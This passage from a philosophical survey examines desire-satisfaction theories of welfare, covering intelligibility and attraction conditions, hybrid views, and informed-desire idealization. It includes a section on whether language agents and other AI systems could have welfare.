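3. Check that her description is true and that people who don't share the desire could understand it. A woman who wants to watch the sunset because it is loud fails, since sunsets are silent. A man who says he operates a jackhammer to relax has to explain how anyone could find that relaxing.
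4. If the description passes, satisfying the desire adds something to her welfare. It may still be bad for her overall, as smoking usually is for a smoker who enjoys it.

Suppose a woman wants to sit on her deck and watch the sunset. For Bruckner, satisfying this desire benefits her if she says that the colours are gorgeous. But if she says that it must be a habit, and can't name anything she likes about it even when pressed, then watching the sunset does her no good, however respectable a pastime it is.

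The grass-counter might say that counting soothes him, like a walk on the beach, or that he loves noticing how the blades differ. If so, satisfying his desire benefits him too. Bruckner's main argument is that the grass-counter's desire and the sunset-watcher's have the same status. We don't ask her to explain her desire because we can guess what she would say, but she needs an answer as much as he does. Radio Man has no answer to give, so satisfying his desire doesn't benefit him.

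People can understand the answer without approving of it. Bruckner borrows another of Anscombe's examples, in which a trapped Nazi who is about to die sets up a mortar to kill Jews. He thinks this is a fitting way for a Nazi to spend his last hour. We can see what attracts him, although we find it abhorrent. Bruckner therefore accepts that satisfying a cruel desire can benefit the person who has it, however wrong it is to act on it.

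### People who cannot say

One objection to Bruckner's condition is that babies and cats can't say what appeals to them about milk. He replies that what is good for a creature depends on its kind, and that his condition applies only to normal adults, who can reflect and give reasons. He offers no theory of welfare for babies or dogs.

Lin's example of the baby who grows up threatens Bruckner's view less than Dorsey's. Bruckner requires only that she be able to say what she likes about a thing if someone asks, not that she form any beliefs about her own good. Splashing in puddles can therefore remain good for her even if she never thinks about why.

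Inarticulate adults are a harder test. Bruckner describes a woman who wants to walk on the beach but can't say why. Asked whether it relaxes her, as walking in the woods does, she can neither confirm nor deny it. He concludes that walking on the beach isn't good for her. Yet he treats an adult who could never describe anything she wanted like a baby, to whom the condition doesn't apply. Walking on the beach might therefore still be good for this second woman on some other theory. It would be odd if the first woman missed out on this benefit because she can explain all her other desires.

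Bruckner is more lenient with a heavy metal fan who can say only "I like it". He takes the fan to mean that the music gives him pleasure, and we already know how music can do that. Someone who says the same about owning a pin must explain more. If "I like it" means only that the person feels attracted to the thing, Bruckner thinks the answer fails.

### Description or attraction?

Lin (2016), in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, agrees with Bruckner's verdicts about the cases but rejects Bruckner's explanation of them. On Lin's alternative, satisfying a desire benefits a person because something about its object attracts her, whether or not she could describe it. Her ability to describe what she likes about a walk on the beach is good evidence that it attracts her, but it is hard to see how that ability could make the walk good for her.

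Bruckner and Wolf, in *Belief, Desire, and Giving and Asking for Reasons*, reply that Lin has merely restated Bruckner's account. They analyse desire by its role in our reasoning, and argue that the two accounts count the same desires because of what it is to have a desire. This analysis may work for adults, but babies and cats seem to want things without being able to give reasons for anything. If they do, it must be possible to be attracted to something without being able to describe it.

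Bruckner's own defence of the condition also seems to favour Lin. Whether other people can understand a person's desire matters to her welfare, he argues, because a successful description justifies the desire and doesn't merely explain it. If a woman says that the drug she has just injected always makes her want a certain thing, we understand why she wants it, but she hasn't shown that getting it would benefit her in any way.

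However, he can't require much justification, because he allows that microwaving cats could benefit a man who finds the smell interesting. The man's description identifies what attracts him, but it hardly shows that microwaving cats is worth doing. And if the drug user's answer fails because she hasn't mentioned anything that attracts her, attraction explains both verdicts. Heathwood likewise came to count only desires that involve genuine attraction.

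Another suspicion is that these people benefit from pleasure rather than from getting what they want. The grass-counter finds counting soothing, the icicle man loves the crash, and the lint collector looks forward to the size of the heap. To distinguish his view from hedonism, Bruckner describes how he and his wife bought a dishwasher when they were young. The pleasure of not washing dishes by hand soon wore off, but they still wanted not to do it, and he thinks they were still better off.

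A hedonist can easily explain this, because they would have found washing up unpleasant every evening. A clearer example would be a benefit that never affects anyone's experience, like the accuracy of Vera's catalogue of mosses. Vera could meet Bruckner's condition by saying that she wants a complete record of the island's plants.

### Accepting the result

Some theorists see no need for a condition. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends Sufficiency without restrictions. He says he wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime and Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue. He thinks that if either is true, his life is slightly better for it.

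Lukas thinks this sounds absurd because we mistake a negligible benefit for no benefit at all. A person has an enormous number of desires over a lifetime. Most are about things such as her own work, family and comfort, and these matter most to how her life goes. The wish about the atoms is "just one measly desire" among them. If the satisfied desires in a life have a total strength of 100,000 and this one has a strength of 1, it contributes 0.001 per cent of the total.

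Most of Lukas's examples are remote as well as trivial, because they concern things that have nothing to do with him. Barrett calls the difficulty about remote desires the "scope problem". The grass-counter raises a different difficulty, since counting is the main activity of his life. As Bruckner points out, we can't dismiss *his* desire as one among millions. Our doubts about trivial benefits seem to grow as the desire becomes more important to the person, since few people would worry about a man who spent one afternoon counting grass. If we doubted these benefits only because they are small, our doubts should fade instead.

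Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, has an explanation that fits this pattern better. He remarks that an afternoon spent throwing a ball against a wall is quaint, but a lifetime of it is pathetic. He then asks what we could mean by calling such an activity pointless:

- We might mean that it is a poor means to some further goal. But a desire account counts only what people want for its own sake, so this is irrelevant.
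- We might mean that it has no moral value. But neither does playing the piano, collecting stamps or climbing rocks.
- We might mean that it isn't fun. But counting grass can be fun for someone who likes it.
- We might mean that it lacks excellence. Heathwood thinks this is true, but that excellence is a different measure of a life from welfare.

On this view, the grass-counter's life can go very well *for him* and still be a poor life in other respects. We care about achievement and dignity as well as welfare, so we are reluctant to praise his life. Heathwood adds that stopping the man from counting would probably harm him. Heathwood makes a similar claim about twins in a dentist's waiting room, one happily listening to Muzak and the other to Mozart. If they want and enjoy their music equally, he sees no reason to think the Mozart lover is better off during that hour.

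A critic might reply that no parent, thinking of her child's own sake, would hope for the child to spend a lifetime counting blades of grass, even if the child would love it. But like the mother of Barrett's villain, a parent could want something for her child's sake without thinking that it would increase the child's welfare. The parent's attitude therefore doesn't refute Heathwood, though it shows how hard it is to tell judgements about welfare from judgements about other kinds of value.

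Heathwood thought the simple account he was defending was probably false anyway. Remote desires troubled him, but Lukas accepts their relevance.

### Imagining the grass-counter in full

Philosophers often use "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose desires are bizarre but consistent, to attack the view that our reasons for action depend on our attitudes. In 2009 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that we tend to imagine these people in too little detail, and that we should imagine them "in full and accurate depth" before trusting our intuitions about them. When we try, she argues, we find either that their desires do give them reasons or that we can't conceive of such a person after all.

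One of Street's examples, taken from Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday, so he schedules an agonizing operation for a Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post about Street's paper, considers a version in which his preferences change at midnight and he spends the day regretting his decision. Street pointed out that he would then be at war with himself, with his earlier self plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer. This version is more complicated because it involves a change in preferences as well as a strange preference.

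Bruckner applies Street's demand to welfare too, although he warns that reasons and welfare are different topics. Suppose the grass-counter kneels in a square, marking off a patch with string. He loses his place at 4,312, swears and starts again, then finishes at noon and goes home tired and content. It is hard to be confident that his morning did him no good. Now suppose he counts with a blank face, doesn't care whether he finishes, and feels nothing when he does. He is then much like Radio Man, and it is easy to believe that he gains nothing. The original example seems a strong objection partly because it leaves open which man we should imagine.

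Even if we imagine that Vera is devoted to counting grass and enjoys it, many people will still doubt that she benefits from her count being *correct*.

### Requiring a worthwhile object

People who think that Vera gained nothing from the accuracy of her count may conclude that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if its object is worth wanting. An objectivist can say that worthwhile things benefit us whether we want them or not, but this conflicts with the resonance constraint. On the objectivist's view, if playing the cello is worthwhile in itself, a boy who loathes it benefits from each hour his parents make him play, even if he never comes to care about it.

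A *hybrid* theory avoids this by requiring that the person want the thing and that it be worth wanting. Parfit suggested something like this at the end of his essay on what makes a life go best, and William Lauinger has since developed a detailed version. Susan Wolf holds a similar view about meaning in life, which she thinks arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Her examples of strange desires include wanting to copy out *War and Peace* by hand.

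Hybrid theorists can accept the resonance constraint, since on their view nothing benefits a person who is completely indifferent to it. They reject Presumption instead. This has an awkward consequence for Rawls's original character, who enjoys nothing except counting grass. Counting does him no good if it isn't worthwhile, and nothing else does him any good if he doesn't want anything else. His welfare would then be the same whether we let him roam the parks or locked him indoors. The theory technically satisfies the resonance constraint, but the man would surely find this conception of his good alienating.

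A hybrid theorist could reply that enjoyment is itself worth wanting. The man would then benefit from his mornings in the park, though perhaps not from getting the number right. This reply seems plausible, but it concedes most of what the desire theorist wanted to say about trivial desires. It also faces Sobel's argument that enjoyment may depend on a bare liking, which needn't respond to anything worthwhile.

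Hybrid theorists also need a standard of worth that excludes grass-counting. Bruckner objects that critics often assume the activity is worthless, which begs the question as badly as a hedonist does in arguing that virtue can't benefit anyone unless it is pleasant. Rawls's Aristotelian Principle might suggest a standard based on the complexity of the skills an activity uses. That standard would count chess and rock climbing as worthwhile and exclude counting grass, but it would also exclude taking a hot bath.

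## Does it help to count only what genuinely attracts a person?

Hybrid theorists need a standard of worth because they ask whether the object of a desire deserves to be wanted. In later work, Heathwood asks instead how the person wants it. On his view, satisfying a desire benefits someone only if its object appeals to her. The object need not be worthwhile, and she need not think it is. If he is right, a preference theorist can set aside moral preferences whose objects don't appeal to the person, and compulsions she can't explain, without deciding which value judgements are correct.

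### Two senses of "desire"

The philosopher Justin Gosling described a man who longs for a walk in the country but reluctantly gives it up to spend the afternoon with a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. The man would later say that he hadn't wanted to visit. Someone could reply that he was free to go for the walk, so he must have wanted the visit more. Both remarks sound true, but they contradict each other if "want" means the same thing in each. Heathwood concludes that the word has two senses.

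To desire something in the *behavioural* sense is to be disposed to try to bring it about, so a person wants to do whatever she does voluntarily. To desire something in the *genuine-attraction* sense is to find it appealing, be at least somewhat enthusiastic about it, and tend to view it with pleasure. A person can voluntarily do something she has no desire to do in this second sense. Heathwood finds versions of the distinction in about a dozen other philosophers, including David Hume, who contrasted "calm" and "violent" passions. This makes it hard to accuse Heathwood of inventing the distinction to rescue desire theories.

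The two senses also differ in how strength is measured. Behavioural strength depends on what a person would choose, and it gives only an order. If Gosling's man would visit his acquaintance, but would walk if he couldn't visit and nap if he could do neither, then in this sense he wants the visit most, the walk second and the nap third. The strength of an attraction is how much the thing appeals to him. The walk might appeal to him to degree 7, the nap to degree 2 and the visit not at all, in which case he would choose the option that attracts him least.

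Heathwood points out that the resonance constraint supports the second sense, because being disposed to pursue something isn't the same as finding it attractive.

### The pizza and the drug

In *Pig Slice*, you choose to let your friend have the last slice, but eating it yourself appeals to you more. Suppose your craving has a strength of 5 and the thought of your friend enjoying the slice appeals to you with a strength of only 1. Giving the slice away scores 1 − 5 = −4, and eating it scores 5 − 1 = 4. The account now implies that you made a sacrifice, because it no longer counts the strength of your moral preference as measured by your choice.

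Heathwood doesn't exclude moral preferences as such. The public defender still benefits when her clients win, because their success genuinely appeals to her.

The attraction account still has difficulty with people who are passionate about their ideals. If the woman in Adams's example refuses wholeheartedly to abase herself, as she may, the account counts her refusal as a large benefit. Because the account is summative, it can still imply that she loses overall if she gives up enough other satisfactions. But it also implies that the more fervently she refuses, the smaller her sacrifice is, and it isn't obvious that fervour has this effect.

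Radio Man feels no enthusiasm for turning on radios, and Heathwood reads Parfit's addict the same way, so on this account neither benefits from satisfying his desire. But if the drug appeals to the addict, Heathwood accepts that taking it benefits him, even if he wishes he weren't addicted. Parfit would presumably disagree.

A referee suggested a harder case to Heathwood, in which a person is attracted to taking a drug even though she thinks taking it is wrong and it gives her no good feelings. He replies that people usually want drugs for the feelings, so she probably hasn't got what attracted her. But a recovering heroin addict may come to find the ritual of preparing and injecting the drug appealing in itself. Heathwood accepts that performing the ritual does the addict a little good, though the missing high and his dismay at giving in probably outweigh it. This small benefit is believable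 if we think of other rituals people enjoy, but someone who thinks addiction corrupts a person's attractions will want to deny it.

### The smoker and the dinosaur

Heathwood's third case concerns a preference based on a judgement about one's own good. A smoker resolves to quit because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer, and he spends a month fighting intense cravings. Throughout the month he gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke, yet he would surely call the month dreadful.

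Quitting may be very good for the man later, so the problem is about when he benefits. To isolate the month, Heathwood imagines that the man dies at the end of it from an unrelated aneurysm. Abstaining then seems to have made him worse off. If his craving has a strength of 8 each day and not smoking has no appeal, the attraction account gives the month a score of −8 × 30 = −240. If he lives, he avoids a disease that would have frustrated many later desires and cost him years of satisfactions, and these benefits can easily outweigh the 240.

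A theorist who counts only basic desires could reach the same result, because the smoker wants to abstain only as a means to avoiding cancer. Heathwood once accepted this restriction but has come to doubt it. A father may badly want to see A's on his son's report card, and seeing them seems good for him even if he wants them only as a sign of something else. Similarly, Pallies argues that if a man takes pleasure simply in having a carnival ticket, having it benefits him even if he never gets to the carnival. Attraction may therefore explain what theorists hoped to explain by excluding desires for means.

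The fourth case comes from Fred Feldman. Lois is taking some children round a museum when she overhears visitors say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs. She agrees, and so she wants not to be eaten, but she knows that dinosaurs are extinct and feels nothing about it. Her day now contains one more satisfied desire than it would have if she hadn't overheard the remark and had never thought about the matter. A behavioural account, which measures a desire's strength by choice, treats this desire as enormously strong, since she would give up almost anything not to be eaten. It therefore implies that overhearing the visitors did her a great deal of good. The attraction account implies that she didn't benefit, because she has no feelings about the possibility.

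But suppose the remark makes Lois shudder. She now has a genuine aversion to being eaten, and she isn't eaten. Heathwood allows that she would benefit if she thought she might be in danger, but she doesn't seem to benefit if she is only shuddering at an impossible event.

Pallies's distinction between attraction and aversion may help. He describes three violinists who play at a party and never learn whether the guests are listening. Newbie expects to be ignored and would be thrilled to have an audience. Diva takes an audience for granted and would hate to be ignored. Paycheck doesn't care. If the guests listen, that is very good for Newbie but hardly matters for Diva. If they don't, that is very bad for Diva but hardly matters for Newbie. Both women prefer an audience, so a single number for the strength of each woman's preference can't capture this difference. We need one number for how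 good an audience is for her and another for how bad it is for her to lack one.

Pallies argues that pleasure explains the first number and displeasure the second. On his view, *hedonic subjectivism*, a person's attitude makes something good for her if she is disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for her if she is disposed to take displeasure in it. Lois's shudder would then make being eaten bad for her without making it good for her to be left alone.

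### Does the value judgement return?

Attraction itself might involve a kind of evaluation, although Heathwood's account seems to remove value judgements from the explanation of welfare. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies defines wanting something as being disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine having it, or displeasure when you imagine not having it. He argues that this pleasure includes a positive evaluation of its object, so it isn't a mere sensation. When a man feels pleasure at imagining the taste of gin, the gin seems good to him. Smithies thinks this is why the man's desire gives him a reason to order gin, whereas Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios.

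If Smithies is right, every desire that Heathwood counts presents its object as good. Someone who shares Scanlon's suspicions could then ask again whether the object benefits a person because it is good, and attraction is only how the person detects its goodness.

However, Smithies distinguishes this evaluation from a belief. A child or a dog can feel pleasure at the thought of food without judging that food is valuable. The evaluation can also conflict with what a person believes. The smoker's cigarette still seems good to him after he has concluded that it isn't, much as two lines can still look unequal after he has measured them and found them equal. And in matters of taste, such as Sobel's ice cream, there may be no existing value to detect, so attraction may be evaluative without detecting any.

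Pallies describes a person who judges something good without being attracted to it. Eva's parents told her that it was better to walk to work through the park than through the city. She has accepted this since childhood, so she values these walks and believes they are good for her, but she takes no pleasure in them. Suppose she gradually stops valuing them and forgets that she ever did. It is hard to see what she has lost. This supports the attraction account, although Eva has also never examined the belief she took from her parents, and that may be part of why we doubt that the walks benefit her.

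Freud is a better test because he refused painkillers after a lifetime of reflection. If thinking clearly still appealed to him in his pain, Heathwood can agree that he benefited from it. But if he refused the drugs out of resolve alone, the account implies that getting what he chose did him no good in itself. Some people will accept that, but others will think a considered judgement about how to spend one's last months deserves some weight even without enthusiasm.

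Most evaluatively loaded preferences involve both attraction and judgement. The novelist is excited about her book because she believes it is worth writing, so the attraction account counts her preference. The attraction account therefore does no better than the simple account if she is wrong about the book and never finds out.

### Does the account collapse into hedonism?

If a desire counts only when its object appeals to the person, perhaps the benefit comes entirely from pleasure. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), Heathwood argued that the most plausible version of hedonism is the same as the most plausible version of the desire theory. He thought pleasure was the subjective satisfaction of desire, which means wanting something while believing that one has it. His later paper doesn't depend on this claim, but he still thinks that if something attracts a person and she believes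 it has happened, she thereby takes pleasure in it.

The two theories have different implications when such a belief is false. Vera could take the same pleasure in the thought that her catalogue of mosses was accurate even if it wasn't, so an ordinary hedonist must say that her life goes equally well either way. But the accuracy itself attracts her, so a theorist who counts satisfied attractions can say that she is better off if the catalogue is accurate.

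Pallies defends his view against the charge of hedonism with the case of Newbie, who would enjoy the thought of an attentive audience whether or not she had one. He thinks her life contains one more good if the guests are listening. The same reasoning explains what a person in the experience machine would miss. So pleasure can determine which things are good for someone without being the only thing that is good for them.

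If enthusiasm is so important, a hedonist might ask why anything else should matter. Fanciullo argues in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare* that desire and aversion affect how well a life goes only through the distinctive feelings they produce. If this is right, the accuracy of Vera's catalogue adds nothing to her life. A desire theorist can only appeal to the intuition that it does, which is fairly strong in Vera's case but much weaker when she counts grass.

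Smithies thinks that theorists should reject pure desire accounts of welfare for a different reason. On his theory, desire requires the ability to imagine things being otherwise, so some simple animals may feel pleasure but have no desires. Since such an animal can clearly do well or badly, he proposes counting pleasure as well as desire. Someone who started from the resonance constraint can readily accept this, because both pleasure and desire involve the creature responding favourably to what it gets.

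### When depression dulls attraction

Depression can leave a person unmoved by things she has cared about for years, so an account based on attraction has to explain what happens to her welfare. In *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) considers the objection that desire theories can't explain why severe depression makes people worse off, since someone who has stopped wanting things has few desires left to frustrate. Mariqueo-Russell replies, in part, that desires don't always motivate people in proportion to their strength. A woman who can't get out of bed may still strongly want to see her friends. Mariqueo-Russell also holds that people have standing aversions to certain feelings, which would help explain why misery is bad for someone who wants very little.

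This is a good answer when depression affects only motivation, but depression can also affect the attraction itself. Smithies describes Barbara, who is watching an unusual sport in a bar. She doesn't know she is depressed, and she asks the bartender to leave the game on, hoping to start enjoying it. When he does, she feels nothing. Smithies says she is still disposed to feel pleasure, but her depression blocks the disposition, much as packing material can stop a fragile glass from breaking.

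If blocked dispositions count, Barbara benefits from the game even though it leaves her numb, which is hard to believe. But suppose her daughter recovers from a serious illness while Barbara is still depressed. If only felt attractions count, the recovery does Barbara no good until her depression lifts, and none at all if it never does. That seems wrong too, given how much she has always cared about her daughter.

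The better option is probably to count the dispositions and explain the difference by their depth. Barbara was never more than mildly interested in the game, whereas her love for her daughter has shaped her life. But a theorist who counts dispositions must accept that a person can be strongly attracted to something while feeling no enthusiasm for it, perhaps for years. Such a person will have trouble telling by introspection whether she wants it in the sense that matters or merely thinks she should.

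### Welfare without revealed preference

Heathwood's account also gives up the link between choice and welfare that economists have relied on. D.M. Winch's textbook on welfare economics, which Heathwood quotes, defines utility as "that which the individual attempts to maximize" and treats having more of it as being better off. Anyone who judged by choices alone would conclude that Gosling's man had the afternoon he wanted and that the month went very well for the smoker.

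If choices don't reveal attraction, we need another way to measure it. On Smithies's theory, you can learn whether you want another glass of wine by imagining it and noticing how you feel. Other people have to ask you or infer it from your behaviour. But people's answers may reflect what they think they *ought* to find attractive. A man who believes cultivated people love Rembrandt may sincerely say he is looking forward to a Rembrandt exhibition even if the prospect doesn't attract him. Value judgements can therefore distort the measurement of attraction even if they play no part in the theory.

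The account also gives a person's considered wishes less authority. Harsanyi took Jack's considered wish to quit smoking to determine what he preferred. Heathwood would deny that it determines how well Jack is doing today, though he can agree that quitting is best for Jack in the long run.

On the other hand, attraction comes in degrees, so it could in principle supply the quantities that a summative account adds up. Counting only attraction also reduces the double counting in Gibbard's cake example. If Desdemona favours an equal split on principle, without any feeling about Iago's share, only their two appetites for cake count. But if she is fond of Iago, his enjoyment will also appeal to her, and the total will include it twice.

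### Does Deep Blue benefit from winning?

A critic might say that Heathwood excludes too much. Imagine a perfectly cool and rational being that has desires only in the behavioural sense. It excels at chess, aims to win, and wins. Surely things have gone better for it than if it had lost.

Heathwood thinks this seems right only because we imagine someone like Spock from *Star Trek*. Spock seems detached, but some things appeal to him, and he even cries. The being in the example must have no interest in winning and not mind losing. It wins games the way IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does, or the way Radio Man turns on radios. Heathwood concludes that neither winning nor anything else benefits it. At most, winning is good for it in the sense that oil changes are good for cars, and he thinks this kind of goodness has no moral importance.

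By contrast, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that there is a significant probability that some AI systems have welfare or soon will, even if those systems aren't conscious. Their main examples are more recent machines called *language agents*, which combine a language model with a memory and a planning procedure. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a group of them in 2023 and placed them in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a file of English sentences recording its observations and goals, and used the language model to plan its next day. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

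Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first argue that such an agent has desires according to most theories of desire. The sentences in its file represent possible states of the world and help to cause its behaviour, and we can predict that behaviour by treating the sentences as beliefs and desires. They then argue that, on a desire-satisfaction account, anything with desires can benefit from getting what it wants.

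They recognise that Heathwood would reject the second step, so they suggest an account of genuine attraction that doesn't require feelings. In a compulsion, something such as a chemical addiction produces the urge directly, whatever the person's other goals. In genuine attraction, the disposition to act comes from reasoning about how to achieve one's basic goals. The party-planning agent reasons this way, so it could count as genuinely attracted to sending out invitations.

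This criterion separates Radio Man from ordinary people, but it gives the wrong results for the smoker. His refusal to smoke comes from reasoning about how to avoid cancer, while his craving comes from a chemical addiction. The criterion therefore implies that he is genuinely attracted to *not* smoking and merely compelled to smoke, so he had a good month. Gosling's man also reasoned his way to visiting his acquaintance, but the visit didn't appeal to him. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have identified a real difference in whether a person's reasoning controls an action. Heathwood's distinction, however, concerns whether something appeals to a person, and an action she reasoned her way to may or may not appeal to her.

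In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) makes a related criticism of arguments that infer unconscious welfare from unconscious desires. Desires plausibly needn't be conscious if "desire" means a disposition to act, but the claim that satisfying them is a benefit is plausible only if the word means something closer to attraction. An argument that uses the word in both ways doesn't establish its conclusion. Mogensen adds that, on the behavioural reading, a corporation like Samsung might have welfare too because it pursues goals, yet nobody feels sympathy for it.

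#### Could there be attraction without consciousness?

Mogensen takes attraction to involve positive emotion or some similar state, and argues that such states may occur unconsciously. He therefore leaves open whether beings that aren't conscious can benefit. In experiments by Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge, people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces changed how much thirsty participants poured and drank, but didn't change how participants said they felt. This is modest evidence for unconscious emotion, because the participants may have had faint feelings that they failed to report.

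Pallies and Smithies both tie desire or welfare more closely to felt pleasure. They therefore deny that achieving goals benefits what the philosopher David Chalmers calls *Vulcans*, conscious beings that pursue serious intellectual and moral goals but never feel pleasure or displeasure. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to treat their lives as worthless. Pallies replies by imagining a being that collects rare flowers while its conscious experience is like placidly watching a film of the search. It makes plans and even smiles when it finds a flower, but it doesn't care at all about finding one. He challenges Chalmers to say what, other than pleasure or displeasure, a Vulcan experiences that this being doesn't.

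Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a similar thought experiment for a different purpose. They imagine an unconscious being that behaves just like a human, then add a single unchanging experience of white. They argue that if satisfying its desires didn't benefit the being before, adding this experience can't change that. This seems right, and it counts against the view that any kind of consciousness is enough to turn satisfied desires into benefits. But it doesn't count against Heathwood or Pallies, because an experience of white isn't an attraction to anything.

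It is unclear what the attraction account implies about present AI systems. Mogensen notes that many theories of emotion require a creature to monitor the state of its own body, such as its heart rate. If these theories are correct, a language model without a body might be conscious but not attracted to anything. But they describe animals, and Mogensen warns that they may be too narrow to apply to machines. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* proposes two other theories of which desires matter for welfare, and both suggest that AI systems can have such desires if they can have any desires. By contrast, *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* argues that the leading versions of hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories do not imply that existing systems have welfare. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, holds that sentience should remain a requirement.

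The disagreement affects what an experiment on a machine could establish. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes tests that combine a model's stated preferences with its behaviour, assuming that preference satisfaction is connected to welfare even in AI. If behavioural desires are enough, consistent results would be evidence about what benefits the model. On Heathwood's account, consistent choices show only that the model is disposed to choose that way. Its statements that a task appeals to it would be better evidence if we could rule out that it was merely reproducing how people write about tasks they enjoy.

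## Does better information correct the value judgements in preferences?

The attraction account does not correct attractions that rest on a mistake, such as the novelist's excitement about a book she overrates. An older remedy for mistaken preferences is to *idealize* them, which means asking what a person would want if she knew more. Philosophers usually hope this will remove the bad preferences without their having to judge what is good for her.

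### Three ways to idealize

Someone could at least begin to carry out Brandt's test. She would repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she could and at the moments when they bear on what she wants. Suppose a man refuses every job in another city because his family moved when he was nine and he was miserable. He might remind himself that his parents were divorcing that year, and that he has since enjoyed living in two other places. His aversion is rational only if it survives these reminders. Brandt called the process "cognitive psychotherapy", and he wanted nobody to influence it with praise, blame or evaluative language.

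Harsanyi's 1982 definition of a person's *true* preferences describes an ideal state of mind rather than a procedure. She must have full information and be, in words Fumagalli quotes, "in a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". Harsanyi later excluded "spurious" preferences, which according to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng include those involved in compulsive behaviour and self-deception. So he apparently did not expect facts alone to correct the preferences of his compulsive hand-washers.

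Both procedures can recommend things that only the better-informed person could enjoy. Heathwood quotes Griffin's example of caviar. Griffin might want it if he fully appreciated every food, but giving it to him now, before he has trained his palate, would not benefit him.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by making the informed person an adviser. The adviser, A+, is an actual person, A, with complete factual knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends. We ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find herself in A's position, rather than what A+ wants for herself.

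Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this and knows how distasteful Lonnie will find clear liquids, but would still want him to want them. So clear liquids are good for Lonnie and milk isn't, although he wants only the milk.

### False medicine and noble pain

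Greta drinks a herbal liquid every morning because she believes it is medicine for her joints, but it is only water, herbs and dye. If she sees a laboratory report on the drink, she will stop wanting it. All three procedures therefore imply that the drink does her no good, without relying on a premise about what is good for people.

Agnes has chronic back pain, and a safe, cheap tablet would relieve it. She refuses it because she thinks that suffering ennobles her. She knows how the tablet works, what the pain feels like and how she would spend her days without it. If we think she is making a mistake, we will struggle to name a fact she has missed.

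If Agnes means that pain makes people more patient and sympathetic, a psychologist could test her claim, and she might give it up after seeing the results. Many value judgements contain factual claims like this, so information can correct more of them than one might expect. But suppose Agnes admits that pain has made her no kinder or wiser, and still thinks that bearing it is noble and makes her life better. Facts about her back or the tablets would not contradict that judgement.

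Imagining the pain more vividly won't help, since Agnes feels it every day. Brandt's procedure might lead her to reflect that she took over her view from a stern grandmother, and her preference might then fade. But people also learn from their grandmothers that kindness matters, and the procedure can weaken that true belief as easily as a false one. Consistency doesn't settle the matter either. If Agnes gives her daughter aspirin for a headache, she may notice a tension with her own refusal, but she could resolve it either by taking the tablet or by withholding the aspirin.

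A preference theorist can deny that Agnes is mistaken. Railton accepts that some people may be constituted so that they need unappetizing things to flourish. He would rather call such things morally or aesthetically bad than insist that they could never be good for anyone. Heathwood said much the same about the grass-counter. However, Agnes makes a claim about her own good that the grass-counter need not make. If Agnes-Plus would want Agnes to go on refusing the tablet, refusing is good for Agnes, and so her belief that it is good for her is true. The procedure therefore fails to test that belief as it was supposed to, because the belief produced the very preference that makes it true.

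A theorist who thinks Agnes is wrong would do better to suggest that she may want to be noble for its own sake, and want the pain only as a means to that. If bearing needless pain isn't noble, she isn't getting what she basically wants. We could therefore correct her preference for pain by giving Agnes-Plus knowledge of what is noble. This isn't circular, as long as we don't define nobility as whatever makes a person better off. We could likewise give the novelist's adviser sound literary judgement.

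Few theorists who idealize would accept this, because they want to explain welfare without appealing to value judgements. Heathwood defines the informed desire theory by what a person would want if she vividly appreciated all the *non-evaluative* facts. Railton hoped to fit value into the empirical sciences' picture of the world. Someone who believes in facts about nobility and literary merit also has less reason to doubt that there are independent facts about welfare. And the remedy doesn't work at all for a person who thinks pain is simply good for her, and not because she thinks it is noble.

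### Advisers who know or care about welfare

To correct that person, a theorist could include the true theory of welfare among the things the adviser knows. The philosopher Alexander Sarch points out, in a remark that Fumagalli quotes, that the account would then become "unilluminating". It would amount to this:

*x* is good for *S* if and only if *S* would want *x* for herself if she knew what was good for *S*.

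That may well be true, but a hedonist and an objective list theorist could both accept it. To apply it to Agnes, we would first have to know whether pain is good for her.

A similar circle appears when we specify the adviser's motives. Heathwood imagines that a fully informed Griffin might despise his ignorant actual self and think, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me". We could rule this out by making the adviser benevolent, as in a version Richard Arneson describes, where the adviser's only aim is to promote the advised person's well-being. But then what is good for a person is whatever someone who wanted what was good for her would want her to get.

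### Can anyone be fully informed?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. To rank the lives open to a person, her informed self would have to know what living each one is like, but having some experiences rules out having others. In Sobel's example of a first kiss, someone who has already experienced many possible kisses can no longer find out what another would be like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

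*Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's outline of the argument on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two ways of constructing the informed self. A *serial* agent lives the possible lives one after another, so each life affects how she experiences the next. An *amnesiac* agent forgets each life before she begins another, so she comes to each one fresh, but she may rank the lives differently depending on which one she is living. After years in a convent, she might rank the convent above a career as a nightclub singer, and after years in nightclubs she might reverse the ranking. Someone would then have to decide which ranking to trust.

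Railton anticipated part of this problem. He suggested that we could reach A+ by a long series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on what A wants. He admitted that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter, which he called a big "if". First kisses are a case where the order does matter.

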